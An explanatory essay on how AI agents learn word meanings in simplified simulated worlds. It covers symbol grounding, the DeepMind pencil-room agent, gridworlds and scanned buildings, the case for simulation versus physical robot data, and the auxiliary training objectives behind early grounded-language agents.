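# Simplified simulated environments in the study of grounded language acquisition, and what they show about real-world settings

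## What is grounded language acquisition, and what is a simplified simulated environment?

Grounded language acquisition is the learning of what words and phrases mean from perception and action, and not only from other words. Researchers in artificial intelligence study it by training an agent, a program that receives observations of a world along with an instruction in words, and chooses actions. The world is usually a simulation, a second program that determines what the agent observes after each action. A simplified simulated environment leaves out most of what a real place contains. It may have one room, a few dozen kinds of object and a very small vocabulary.

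### One episode

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which an agent starts at the back of a small rectangular room. Two objects, one of them a pencil, rotate at the front. The agent receives the word "pencil" and an 84-by-84-pixel colour picture of its view. It picks one of eight actions, all steps or turns, and receives the next picture. Reaching an object typically takes about 60 actions. The agent gets 10 points for bumping into the pencil and loses 10 for bumping into the other object. If it touches neither within 100 actions, it gets nothing. After any of these outcomes, a new attempt begins with another word and another pair of objects.

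The agent's observation is the picture and the word together, its instruction is the word alone, and its reward is the points. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to success, failure or time-out.

The agent's neural network starts with random numbers, so it contains no information about what a pencil is, what the agent's eight actions do, or how the word relates to the points. The agent never receives a definition. The full vocabulary is 56 words: forty shapes, ten colours, and a few others such as "striped", "darker" and "left". When the instruction is "blue", any blue object counts as correct.

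The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action given what the agent has observed so far. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Hermann, Hill and colleagues, in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), trained a similar agent and defined the return as r₁ + λr₂ + λ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at the coming steps and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.99, ten points sixty steps away count for about 5.5 points now. The agent has to learn to see, steer and connect a word with a shape, all at once, from this delayed reward.

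Hill and colleagues list several ways their agent differs from a child. It receives each word as a ready-made symbol, so it never has to find word boundaries in a stream of speech. It has no other people to watch for cues, and it can't learn a name from one hearing, as young children can. It also learns almost entirely by being rewarded for obeying orders, an experience that is common for children in some cultures but rare in others.

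### The symbol grounding problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the standard argument for why a language learner needs contact with the world as well as definitions. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more unknown characters. This is hard but perhaps possible for someone who already speaks another language, since codebreakers have managed something like it. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language, and he argues that a program that only shuffles symbols according to their shapes is in the same position. Its output may make sense to us, but only because we supply the meaning.

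Harnad considers the reply that symbols only need connecting to the world "in the right way", and answers that finding the right way is very nearly the whole problem of cognition. He sketches a solution that starts with the senses. The learner first forms internal copies of the shapes that things project onto its senses, which are enough for judging whether two views are alike. It then learns filters that keep only the features that distinguish, say, horses from everything a horse might be confused with, and attaches a name to the output of each filter. Once some names are grounded this way, the learner can acquire others from descriptions. For example, a learner who can already pick out pencils and wax could make some sense of "a crayon is a pencil made of wax". Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the filters. The pencil agent has roughly the lower half of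 this design, a network that extracts features from pictures and links them to a word, but it lacks the system of descriptions.

Harnad introduced the symbol grounding problem alongside John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Searle's argument applies to both neural networks and symbolic programs, while Harnad's applies only to symbolic programs. So an agent could meet Harnad's demand for sensory grounding without answering Searle's objection.

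"Grounding" has a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, which *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) traces to the original problem, the meaning must belong to the system itself, and correct behaviour is not enough to prove that it does. In the weak sense, which engineers often settle for, a word needs only a dependable link to the things, properties or actions it refers to. An agent that walks to the pencil whenever the word is "pencil" has that link. Points and success counts can measure only grounding in the weak sense.

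Neither sense obviously requires a physical body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) reserve "embodiment" for presence in physical space and define grounding as tying symbols to things outside the symbols, in an environment with consistent rules, so a virtual room qualifies. Other researchers call an agent in such a room "virtually embodied", so agents that do exactly the same thing are described as embodied in some papers and disembodied in others.

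### The many possible referents of a new word

Learning words through contact with the world has its own difficulty, which is that the same situation can fit several meanings. The usual reference is the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language call out "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The speaker's yes or no to "gavagai?" fits the obvious guess, "rabbit", no better than "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief time-slice of a rabbit", because whenever one is present, so are the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine held there is no fact about which translation is correct, not just that the fact is hard to find out.

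Hermann and colleagues address the practical side of Quine's problem, which is that learning without prior knowledge is notoriously difficult when each expression has limitless possible referents. The virtual room makes learning much easier because the agent chooses between only two objects, whose colours vary at random from one episode to the next. An agent that has taken "pencil" to mean "the red one" will often bump into the wrong object and lose points. But training in the room can't rule out Quine's own alternatives, because bumping into a pencil and bumping into an undetached part of a pencil earn the same 10 points in every episode. This hardly matters to an engineer, since the agent walks to the same place either way.

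### Learning a word and following an instruction

An agent can follow the instruction "go to the red house" without having learned any of those words by acting in the world. Terry Winograd's 1972 program SHRDLU carried out typed commands in a small simulated world, but Winograd had written the meaning of every word into it by hand. The pencil agent, by contrast, learned its entire vocabulary from rewarded episodes.

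Most current agents already know a language before they are trained to act in an environment. Google DeepMind has built two agents that play commercial video games on spoken-style commands. The first, SIMA 1, learned its language from scratch, so it could handle only the vocabulary that players had used in its training recordings. Its successor, which the SIMA Team presents in *SIMA 2* (2025), starts from Gemini, Google's large model of text and images. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it works out that this means the red one. It also follows commands in French and Mandarin, although all its training in the games was in English, so it did not learn those languages from the games. The games taught it to turn words it could already use into keystrokes, which is a considerable achievement but a different one from finding out what "red" refers to. A high score from such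 an agent is therefore weak evidence about how words can be learned from perception and action.

Knowing a word also involves more than finding the right object, as Hill and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Their agent can walk to a pencil but has not learned that people write with pencils.

### How agents learn and how researchers score them

The pencil agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives rewards for its own actions and becomes more likely to repeat choices that turn out better than expected. In imitation learning, the agent instead learns to copy recorded demonstrations by predicting what the demonstrator did in each situation under each instruction. The demonstrator can be a person or a hand-written program that can already do the task. Many projects combine the methods. SIMA 2, for example, first copied recorded play and then practised on tasks that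 a program could check.

A zero-shot test gives an agent an instruction, object or place that it never encountered in training, and allows no further learning. If an agent has encountered pink things, striped things and ladders but never "pink striped ladder", the phrase tests whether it can combine words it knows, an ability called systematic generalisation. Zero-shot tests are easy to set up for an agent trained from scratch. It is harder to be sure that anything is new to a pretrained model, which has already learned from huge collections of text and images. The SIMA Team addressed this problem partly by testing on ASKA, a Viking survival game that became available to the public only in June 2024.

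The usual score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task within the allowed number of steps. The criteria for completion vary a good deal, so a 70% success rate in one world may mean something very different from 70% in another. In some worlds, a program checks the positions of the objects. Commercial games rarely expose such information, so the SIMA Team used software to detect on-screen text confirming success, or had five people judge each video. For navigation in scanned buildings, *Causality-based Cross-Modal Representation Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024) states the common rule that the agent must stop within three metres of the goal.

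### From gridworlds to the physical world

The worlds range from a few coloured squares to a real street. The gridworld, at the simple end, is a flat world of square cells in which the agent moves one cell at a time. The best known one for language is *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018). Stylised 3D rooms like the pencil agent's come next. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room, which uses photographic scans of real buildings. Beyond the commercial games, there are now worlds that no one has built by hand. They are produced by a world model, a learned program that generates each new view from the current one and the agent's action. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced one such system.

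| World | What the agent sees | What it can do | Who writes the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld (BabyAI) | The 7×7 cells in front of it, as number codes | Turn left or right, move forward, pick up, drop, open a door, declare itself done | A program, from a fixed grammar |
| Stylised 3D rooms (DeepMind Lab) | A small, low-resolution colour picture | Move, turn, touch an object to choose it | The researchers, as single words or set phrases |
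| Scanned buildings (Room-to-Room) | Photographs of real interiors | Go to a neighbouring viewpoint, turn the camera, stop | Crowd workers, in their own words |
| Commercial games (SIMA 2) | 720p video of the game screen | Press 96 keys, move and click a mouse | Mostly players, with additions from Gemini |
| Generated worlds (Genie 3) | 720p video at 24 frames a second | Mainly move about | Researchers, who set the agent goals |
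| The physical world | Whatever its cameras and other sensors pick up | Whatever its motors allow | Anyone who speaks to it |

In BabyAI, the agent receives each cell as three numbers rather than as an image. The numbers give the type of object, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The agent therefore links the word "ball" to a code that already means ball, without needing the filters that Harnad described. The language is still large, because its few dozen words combine into 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible instructions, such as "put a ball next to the blue door".

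Room-to-Room, by contrast, combines realistic images and human-written instructions with a restricted set of actions. Its images come from 10,800 panoramas of 90 buildings, and almost every coffee mug in them is unique. More than 400 crowd workers wrote its 21,567 instructions, which average 29 words and include such directions as "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall." The agent moves by jumping between fixed viewpoints about 2.25 metres apart. Each viewpoint has 4.1 neighbours on average, and Anderson and colleagues compare this with a gridworld, where a cell has at most four. Unlike the BabyAI agent, it cannot pick anything up. The buildings are also unusually tidy, often luxurious, and almost empty of people.

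A simulated environment can be simple in some ways and rich in others, because fidelity, the closeness of a simulation to reality, has at least three parts: visual (how realistic the images are), control (how realistic the movements and their effects are), and linguistic (how close the instructions are to what people would naturally say). Room-to-Room has high visual and linguistic fidelity but low control fidelity.

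Generated worlds are also uneven. Genie 3 can produce a convincing canyon or Greek temple from a line of text, and its developers have let a SIMA agent pursue goals in these worlds. But the scene stays consistent for only a few minutes, and the agent can do little besides move. The newer Genie 4, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced in *Genie 4* (2026), adds sound and more advanced physics. Google opened it to its top tier of subscribers in November 2026, according to Rivas and Kumar in *Genie 4 is now available* (2026).

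This range raises the questions of why researchers so often choose simple environments and what their results imply for rich ones. Kiela, Bulat and colleagues made an early case for starting simple in *Virtual Embodiment* (2016). A robot could learn what "bumping into a wall" means by bumping into walls, but they thought that, with the learning methods of the time, it would need far longer than a human lifetime to learn much language that way. A virtual agent can bump into virtual walls much faster, and its world can be made more complex as it improves.

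Anderson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the growth will be smooth. A simulator that renders its own images can show only objects that someone has modelled. The open-ended problem of relating language to whatever the world contains then becomes one of choosing from a closed list, and the range of instructions narrows too. The pencil agent's list had forty shapes. Experiments are needed to show whether a longer list eventually amounts to the open-ended problem or remains a different, easier one.

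## Why train in simulation instead of on a physical robot?

In 2016, Kiela and colleagues proposed training machines in virtual environments instead of physical ones, an approach they called "virtual embodiment". Their proposal starts from the view that people's understanding of words depends on what they have sensed and done, so a machine needs experience too. Deep learning systems of the time needed millions of examples to learn narrow tasks that people find trivial, and a physical robot can't gather that many quickly. Kiela and colleagues speculated that doing so would take more than a human lifetime, but they gave no calculation.

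### How long a robot would take

Suppose a physical version of the pencil agent needs one million episodes of 60 actions each. If each action takes one second, and someone needs 30 seconds after each episode to put the objects and the robot back, training would take 90 million seconds, or nearly three years without a break.

1,000,000 × (60 + 30) seconds = 90,000,000 seconds = 25,000 hours ≈ 2.9 years

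That is for one robot that never stops or breaks. BabyAI's gridworld runs at about 3,000 frames a second, so the same 60 million actions take 20,000 seconds, or just under six hours. (This leaves out the computing time for adjusting the network, and a 3D room runs more slowly than a gridworld.)

The resets alone would take one person about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. A laboratory that could afford a hundred robots could finish in ten and a half days, but it would still have to pay for the resets. "A lifetime" is an exaggeration for a vocabulary of 56 words, since one robot could run about 28 million episodes in 80 years at this pace. But Kiela and colleagues were referring to "extensive linguistic capabilities", and nobody knows how many episodes those would take.

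The case for simulation depends mainly on how many episodes the robot needs. If it needed only 1,000, training would take 25 hours, and there would be little reason to use a simulator.

### The five claimed advantages

Speed allows rapid iteration, one of the five advantages that Kiela and colleagues claimed. Researchers can repeat a six-hour experiment the next day with one thing changed, which is impossible when the experiment takes three years.

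Kiela and colleagues also expected training to need no continuous human involvement, because virtual agents could learn from each other. In most later work, a program did the teaching instead. In the pencil room, the simulator chooses the word, places the objects, detects the collision, awards the points and starts again. Training is "autonomous" only in the sense that no human teacher has to take part in each episode. People still model the shapes, write the word list and decide what counts as correct beforehand. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, points out that building a simulation that captures the properties a robot's success depends on is labour-intensive.

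Coding agents may take over some of that labour. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) describes research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and collaborators in which such agents set up simulated scenes and write the reward functions without human demonstrations. O'Shei worries that the robot then adapts to the simulation's assumptions instead of to the friction and sensor noise of a real arm.

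Researchers can also make a virtual world more complex as agents improve, which raises the limit on what agents can achieve in it. Kiela and colleagues drew up a six-level scale for this. At the lowest level, agents carry out simple interactions and may read the state of the world directly. At the highest, agents with several goals communicate, plan and form strategies in an unpredictable world. Kiela's group judged that most work in 2016 had not got beyond the second level, and they wanted purpose-built video games in which people and agents would play together.

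Simulated worlds have grown more complex, from gridworlds to generated landscapes. But most of this growth came from separate projects with separate agents, so it is poor evidence that a single agent can progress from simple worlds to complex ones. Until someone adds what a simulation leaves out, an agent can't discover it by training there. If the simulated pencils can't write, for example, the agent won't find out that real ones do, however long it trains.

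Simulation also lets researchers study ethical problems without immediate damage to the physical world. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, made a similar point about household robots in Imbue's podcast interview *Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley* (2023). He said that a robot using reinforcement learning to practise washing dishes in someone's home would probably break a window, then the dishes and then itself. This is a strong reason to let an untrained agent make its early mistakes in simulation, but a weaker reason to trust the trained agent in a real kitchen, where it may behave differently.

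### What physical robots had learned

Kiela and colleagues thought robotics was not yet a suitable platform for language learning. By then, roboticists had been teaching machines words for over fifteen years, though the vocabularies were small and the machines had a lot of help.

*Learning words from sights and sounds* (Roy and Pentland, 2002) describes CELL, a system that learned from raw speech. The researchers recorded six caregivers playing with their eight- to eleven-month-old babies. The toys came from seven classes: balls, dogs, shoes, keys, horses, cars and trucks. Nobody told the caregivers to teach words. Each caregiver produced about 1,300 utterances, in which only about one word in 13 referred directly to an object. A camera on a robotic arm separately photographed the 42 toys from many angles, and the researchers paired each utterance with pictures of the toy in play at the time.

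CELL searches for a stretch of sound that recurs within a few utterances while similar shapes are in view, and stores the sound and shape together as a guess. It then compares each guess with the others in its memory, using mutual information, a measure of how much one fact reveals about another:

I(A;V) = Σ P(a,v) log [P(a,v) / (P(a) P(v))]

A is 1 if a stored sound is close enough to the candidate word and 0 if it isn't. V is defined the same way for the shape, and the sum covers the four combinations of A and V. "Yeah" scores low because it occurs alongside all sorts of toys, so hearing it gives little information about the shape in view, while "dog" scores high because it occurs mainly with dogs.

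Roy and Pentland graded the 15 best entries for each caregiver. On average, 72% were single English words and 57% also had the right meaning, compared with 31% and 13% for a version that ignored the pictures. They graded fairly generously, accepting "fire" for a fire truck and "lace" for a shoe. This is a practical example of Quine's problem of parts and wholes.

CELL learned from so few utterances partly because its designers had built in so much. It came with a speech-sound recogniser, already trained on transcribed American English, and a method for comparing shapes. Each picture had a plain background and a single object. CELL could not represent colour, size or texture, so it could not learn words for them. It also never acted, since the arm only moved the camera. A child has to learn more of what was built into CELL. *Multimodal language acquisition based on motor learning and interaction*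 (2012) describes how infants' imitation games with caregivers help them learn the units of speech and recognise these units from different speakers.

Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, studied language games, in which the learner has a partner. In his Talking Heads experiment, pairs of software agents looked through swivelling cameras at coloured shapes on a board. One agent produced a word for a shape, the other guessed which shape it meant, and then both adjusted their vocabularies. The agents invented the words. In 2001 Steels and Frédéric Kaplan set up a similar game between a person and AIBO, Sony's robot dog. AIBO learned the names of three objects by strengthening or weakening links between words and colour patterns. The designers had scripted the game, and ready-made speech recognition software supplied the words.

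The body played a larger role in language learning in research with the iCub, an open-source humanoid robot the size of a small child. In 2015, Anthony Morse and colleagues used it to reproduce an experiment in which infants hear an invented name while its object is out of sight. Like the infants, the robot attached the name to whichever object it had previously seen in the place it was now facing. The model also predicted that a change of posture would disrupt this learning, and new experiments with infants confirmed the prediction. The vocabulary was tiny, but a program without a body could hardly have produced that prediction. The iCub has had a free simulator since 2008, and Vadim Tikhanoff, Angelo Cangelosi and Giorgio Metta used it to teach a virtual iCub to handle objects on command. So some roboticists were moving language learning into simulation well before Kiela and colleagues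 made their proposal.

The pencil agent learned 56 words, a large vocabulary compared with these, without a built-in method for comparing shapes. But it received each word as a ready-made symbol and saw only computer graphics, while CELL had to find its words in the speech of people playing with babies.

### The world as its own best model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 1990 that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and contains every detail. He was arguing against robots that planned from a stored description of their surroundings instead of looking again. His point also applies to simulators, which contain only the details their makers considered relevant, and the makers may have chosen badly. In BabyAI, for example, "pick up" refers to a single action that works whenever an empty-handed agent faces an object, so an agent trained there learns nothing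 about grip, weight or dropping things.

Training in the real world introduces no modelling errors, but the real world runs at only one speed, can't be copied, and doesn't reset itself. Many simulators also aren't meant to be models of the world. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) distinguishes a "digital twin", which has to match a real system closely enough for the trained policy to work there, from a crude sandbox for checking that a learning method works at all. A test of whether a network can attach words to shapes needs only a sandbox. I think this justifies using a simulator for such a test, but it doesn't support any claim that the trained agent will be useful elsewhere.

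### Levine's case against substitutes

Levine's objection concerns large robot models. He co-founded Physical Intelligence, which trains such models on real robot data, so he has a stake in the answer. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why robots can't learn from simulators as pilots do. Levine answered that a pilot in a simulator knows the aim is to fly a real aeroplane with passengers on board, while a model trained on simulated and real data has no such aim and learns them as two separate tasks. He added that a system can use experience it generates itself to rehearse and consider alternatives, but that new information about the world has to come from outside.

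In an essay the same year, Levine extended the argument to other substitutes, including videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers. Someone has to design the correspondence between the substitute and the robot. The model can then use only behaviour that is possible in the substitute, works on the robot, and belongs to situations where the model can't tell the two apart. More powerful models are better at telling them apart, so they can use less of this behaviour. Researchers can hide the differences, but this also removes some of the model's ability to notice detail, which is much of the reason for using a powerful model.

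This is a good argument against training only on substitutes, which few people propose, but it leaves open how much real data a robot needs. Substitutes could still provide much of the training, just as tennis players develop much of their skill in drills. *CyberDemo* (2024) challenges the belief that demonstrations on the real robot are always the best way to teach it a task, and argues for collecting human demonstrations in simulation. There is also some evidence against the shrinking overlap, because robot models' internal representations of human and robot behaviour become more alike as the models train on more diverse data. Levine himself told Patel that a model with a strong foundation in real data can make better use of simulation, much as language models trained on human text can then learn from synthetic text.

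The disagreement is therefore largely about when to use simulation and how much. Kiela and colleagues put it at the start of learning. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to learn first by imitating real demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning in simulations derived from real scenes. Vedder's reason is that robot models are still unreliable, and people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task.

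How much the objection matters also depends on the task. Goldberg (2025) reports in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. So a simulated room is probably a better place to learn "pencil" or "blue", which depend on how things look, than "pour" or "squeeze", which depend on contact and force.

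### The growth of physical data

The arithmetic of 2.9 years assumed a single robot and an agent that starts with nothing. Neither assumption describes current robotics.

Robot data traditionally comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records its cameras and joints. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that these recordings closely match what the robot can do, but that each one requires a robot and an operator, and only a fraction are useful. Companies have therefore turned to cheaper methods. Xiaomi (2026) trained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model mostly on recordings from hand-held grippers, which need no robot. NVIDIA films people from their own viewpoint and tracks their heads and hands (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, keeps the data from its parcel-sorting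 machines. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), compares several other collections. The last column of the table converts each one into 90-second episodes like those in the calculation above.

| Collection | What it records | Hours | As 90-second episodes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's own robots | Robots tidying real homes | 7,200 | 0.3 million | Xiaomi |
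| Physical Intelligence's π0 | Robots | Over 10,000 | 0.4 million | 量子位 |
| NVIDIA's GR00T 1.7 | Real demonstrations, first-person human video and simulation | About 40,000 | 1.6 million | 量子位 |
| Xiaomi's hand-held grippers | People using grippers in over 1,700 settings | 100,000 | 4 million | Xiaomi |
| Ambi Robotics | Robots sorting parcels | About 193,000 (22 years) | 7.7 million | Goldberg |
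| NVIDIA's Human-1M | People's heads and hands | 1,000,000, of which 100,000 are public | 40 million | O'Shei |

It is thus now feasible to collect a million episodes' worth of physical experience. The robot company Figure is collecting even faster. 机器之心 reports in *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026) that Figure's users had uploaded over 16 million videos of everyday tasks in four months, and that 30 minutes of new video arrive every second. At that rate, collecting a million hours takes a little over three weeks.

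But the larger collections mostly contain people, or robots that do one job. Video of a hand doesn't record the forces in a robot's joints or what its gripper feels. RAI, a robotics research institute, finds that the internet has plenty of images and sound but little data on force and touch. Hours of data can also be a misleading measure. *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), published by 虎嗅网, reports a discussion with Peng Pai, who develops world models for working robots. He said that 100 kilometres on an empty road may teach a model almost nothing, while one plastic bag at a busy market junction may reveal a real weakness. He thought that nobody could yet verify the industry's figures for how many hours of data a general-purpose robot needs.

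Goldberg's "100,000-year data gap" is roughly how long a person would need to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. In 2025 he put the largest teleoperation dataset at about one year. Even NVIDIA's million hours amount to only 114 years. But the comparison assumes that a robot has to learn as much from its own data as a language model learns from the internet, and current robots don't start from nothing. *The Three Eras of Robot Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained on web images and text has already learned a lot about cups, drawers and apples, and needs to connect that knowledge to movements. A vision-language-action model is such a model trained further to output actions. In effect, pretraining does for it what Roy and Pentland did for CELL by hand, on a vastly larger scale.

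Vedder reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained partly on first-person human video and teleoperation, can control robots on basic tasks zero-shot. Those tasks therefore need no practice episodes, and the number of episodes was what the original calculation depended on most. Rogers reports in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain* that Gemini, the model behind SIMA 2, is also going into humanoids. These robots are still far from dependable. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* lists untangling cables and chopping vegetables among the simple tasks they fail at.

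The 2016 argument for simulation is now much weaker for anyone who wants a robot that follows instructions. It still applies mainly where the robot must learn by trial and error. Levine notes in the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, that most robot learning still relies on demonstrations. A demonstration doesn't show a robot the results of its own mistakes.

The argument for simulation has weakened much less in the study of how words acquire their meaning. Levine told Patel that once his company's π0.5 model was competent enough, people could improve it just by standing beside the robot and telling it to pick up the cup and put it in the sink. People can use language to teach the model to act because it already understands the words. Kiela and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine could learn language by acting. Testing this requires a learner that starts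 without the words, and such a learner still needs a very large number of episodes.

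## How does an agent learn words in a simulated world with no vocabulary built in?

In 2017, Hermann and colleagues built an agent that learns words in a simulated world with no built-in vocabulary. Two of them, Hermann and Hill, also worked on the pencil agent, which has nearly the same design but a simpler language module.

### From picture and instruction to action

The network has four modules. At every step, the vision module turns the picture of the agent's view into a shorter list of numbers. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and then more filters across the results. Its early layers respond to colours and edges, and its later layers to whole shapes. The language module turns the instruction into another list, processing the words in order because the instruction may be a phrase. The mixing module combines the two lists, and the action module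 uses the result to select the agent's next action.

The action module keeps a memory of earlier steps, which the agent needs because it has an egocentric view and loses sight of an object when it turns away. The module outputs a policy and a value. The agent samples its next action from the policy's probabilities, and the value estimates the discounted return from this point on.

*Simulating Early Word Learning in Situated Connectionist Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives the sizes of these lists for the pencil agent. The picture is 21,168 numbers (84 × 84 pixels in three colours). The vision module reduces them to 3,136, the language module represents the word with 128, and the mixing module compresses both outputs into 256. At first, the numbers for "pencil" have no more in common with those for "ladder" than with those for "blue". By the end of training, the shape words have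 clustered together and so have the colour words, although nobody told the agent about these classes.

### The combined objective

Training adjusts all four modules together, and its main aim is to maximise the expected discounted return. Hermann and colleagues also gave the agent four prediction tasks, or auxiliary objectives. These exist only to improve the modules that the agent uses to act. The training program minimises a weighted sum of errors, or losses:

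L = L_A3C + w₁L_view + w₂L_words + w₃L_reward + w₄L_replay

The weights w₁ to w₄ determine how much each prediction task counts.

**L_A3C** is the loss for reinforcement learning itself. It comes from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), whose algorithm, A3C, runs many copies of the agent in parallel and pools what they learn. For a single action a, it is roughly

L_A3C = −(R − V) log π(a) + c(R − V)² − βH

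R is the return that followed the action, V is the agent's earlier estimate of that return, π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action, and c and β are weights. If the agent estimates a return of 2, turns left and then receives 5.5, R − V is 3.5, so the first part of the loss makes turning left more likely in that situation. A return of −5.5 would have made it less likely. The second part moves the estimate from 2 towards 5.5. H is the entropy of the policy, which is about 2.1 when eight actions are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Favouring high entropy keeps the agent from settling on a few actions before it has tried the others.

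**L_view** is the error in predicting the next picture from the current picture and the action. To predict this well, the network has to represent where things are and learn that turning left shifts everything in view to the right.

**L_words** is the error in predicting the instruction from the picture alone. With a vocabulary of 59 words, an untrained network gives each word a probability of about 1/59, so the loss starts at about −log(1/59), or 4.1. The loss can't reach 0 when the picture shows two objects and the instruction names only one.

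**L_reward** is the error in predicting rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced this prediction task. Its network takes three consecutive pictures from the agent's recent past and predicts whether the next reward was positive, negative or zero. Because rewards are rare, the program picks the sequences so that half of them end in one. This doesn't distort the agent's behaviour, since the agent never uses these predictions to choose an action. The pencil agent's version of the task also includes the instruction word, because bumping into a pencil earns points only if the word fits. Hill and colleagues describe this as judging whether the word matches the view.

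**L_replay** repeats the second part of L_A3C on stored experience, another idea from Jaderberg and colleagues. Their agent counted actual rewards only 20 steps ahead and used its own estimate V for later rewards. If such an agent finds the pencil after 60 actions, it learns at first only that the last 20 positions were promising. It improves its estimates for the 20 positions before those only when it passes through similar positions again, and so on back to the start. Replay lets it make some of these improvements without new episodes.

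Jaderberg and colleagues had tested their method on 13 levels of a 3D game that involved no language. They used reward prediction, value replay and a third task, in which the agent learned to change the pixels in different parts of its view. Together, the three tasks raised the agent's average score from 54% to 87% of an expert human's and made learning about ten times faster.

### Why reward alone can fail

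Hermann and colleagues trained several versions of their agent on 59 single-word instructions. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone had learned nothing after millions of episodes. Adding the prediction tasks made learning possible, and the version with all four tasks learned fastest.

Learning is difficult because the reward is sparse. The agent receives at most one per episode, at the end. If an untrained agent in the pencil room runs out of time, it learns nothing about which actions were useful. If it bumps into an object, it has chosen at random, so it wins 10 points half the time and loses 10 the other half, for an average of 0, the same as for never reaching anything. An agent that doesn't know the words therefore has no reason to approach the objects, but without approaching them it gets no evidence about what the words mean.

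The rewards contain the necessary information, because the agent always earns points for choosing a pencil when the word is "pencil". But the agent can use this information only if its vision module already distinguishes pencils from forks, and it has to learn that distinction from the same reward, a single number per episode.

Predicting the next picture gives the network far more to learn from, because each prediction is compared with 21,168 numbers at every step, or about 1.27 million in an episode of 60 actions. Most of these numbers describe the walls and floor, which may be a drawback. Jaderberg and colleagues found that training an agent to reconstruct its current picture sped up early learning but lowered its final scores. They suspected that the training focused on irrelevant parts of the picture, since objects that gave rewards were rarely in view.

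Predicting the words is more directly useful. In the pencil room, there is always a pencil when the instruction is "pencil". When the instruction is one of the other 39 shape words, the second object is a pencil only about one time in 39, if the simulator draws it evenly from the remaining shapes. An agent can therefore learn to link words with pictures even if it has never earned a point. CELL learned from the same kind of evidence when it matched caregivers' speech to pictures of toys. An agent trained to predict the words learns part of its vocabulary by association and the rest from the results of its own actions.

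Later experiments suggest that the failure to learn words from reward alone was less fundamental than it looked in 2017. The pencil agent learned its 56 words with A3C alone, and reward prediction only sped this up. Its task may have been easier, since its language module was a table with one entry per word. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) provide stronger evidence in *IMPALA*. They trained agents without auxiliary predictions on 30 tasks, including language tasks from Hermann's research. On the task of selecting the object that an instruction describes, their agent scored 593.1, compared with 389.5 for a human.

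Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, compared several algorithms on that same task:

| Algorithm | Steps of training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 100 million | 0.2 |
| IMPALA | 1 billion | 618.4 |
| PPO | 100 million | 526.9 |
| Dreamer | 100 million | 665.5 |

After 100 million training steps, IMPALA appeared unable to learn words from reward, but it learned them with more training. PPO, a standard algorithm that also makes no auxiliary predictions, learned them within 100 million steps. The 59-word experiment therefore shows that one algorithm failed with one amount of training, but not that reward is insufficient in principle.

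Agents still seem to learn more efficiently from prediction. Dreamer, which did best, learns a world model and then trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the journal version from 2025, switched off different learning signals on 14 tasks and found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations and much less on predicting rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues found the reverse for reconstruction. The difference may be because Dreamer practises inside its model, so the details that distracted the earlier agent help make Dreamer's practice realistic.

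Prediction doesn't guarantee that an agent will connect words to the right things, though. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) tests agents in 10-by-10 gridworld games, each with a written manual explaining how it works. Dynalang, an earlier world model that reads such text, failed on games that weren't in its training. Its successor adds a mechanism that explicitly matches each entity on the grid to its description, and it performs better on new games.

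### New phrases, comparisons and a second room

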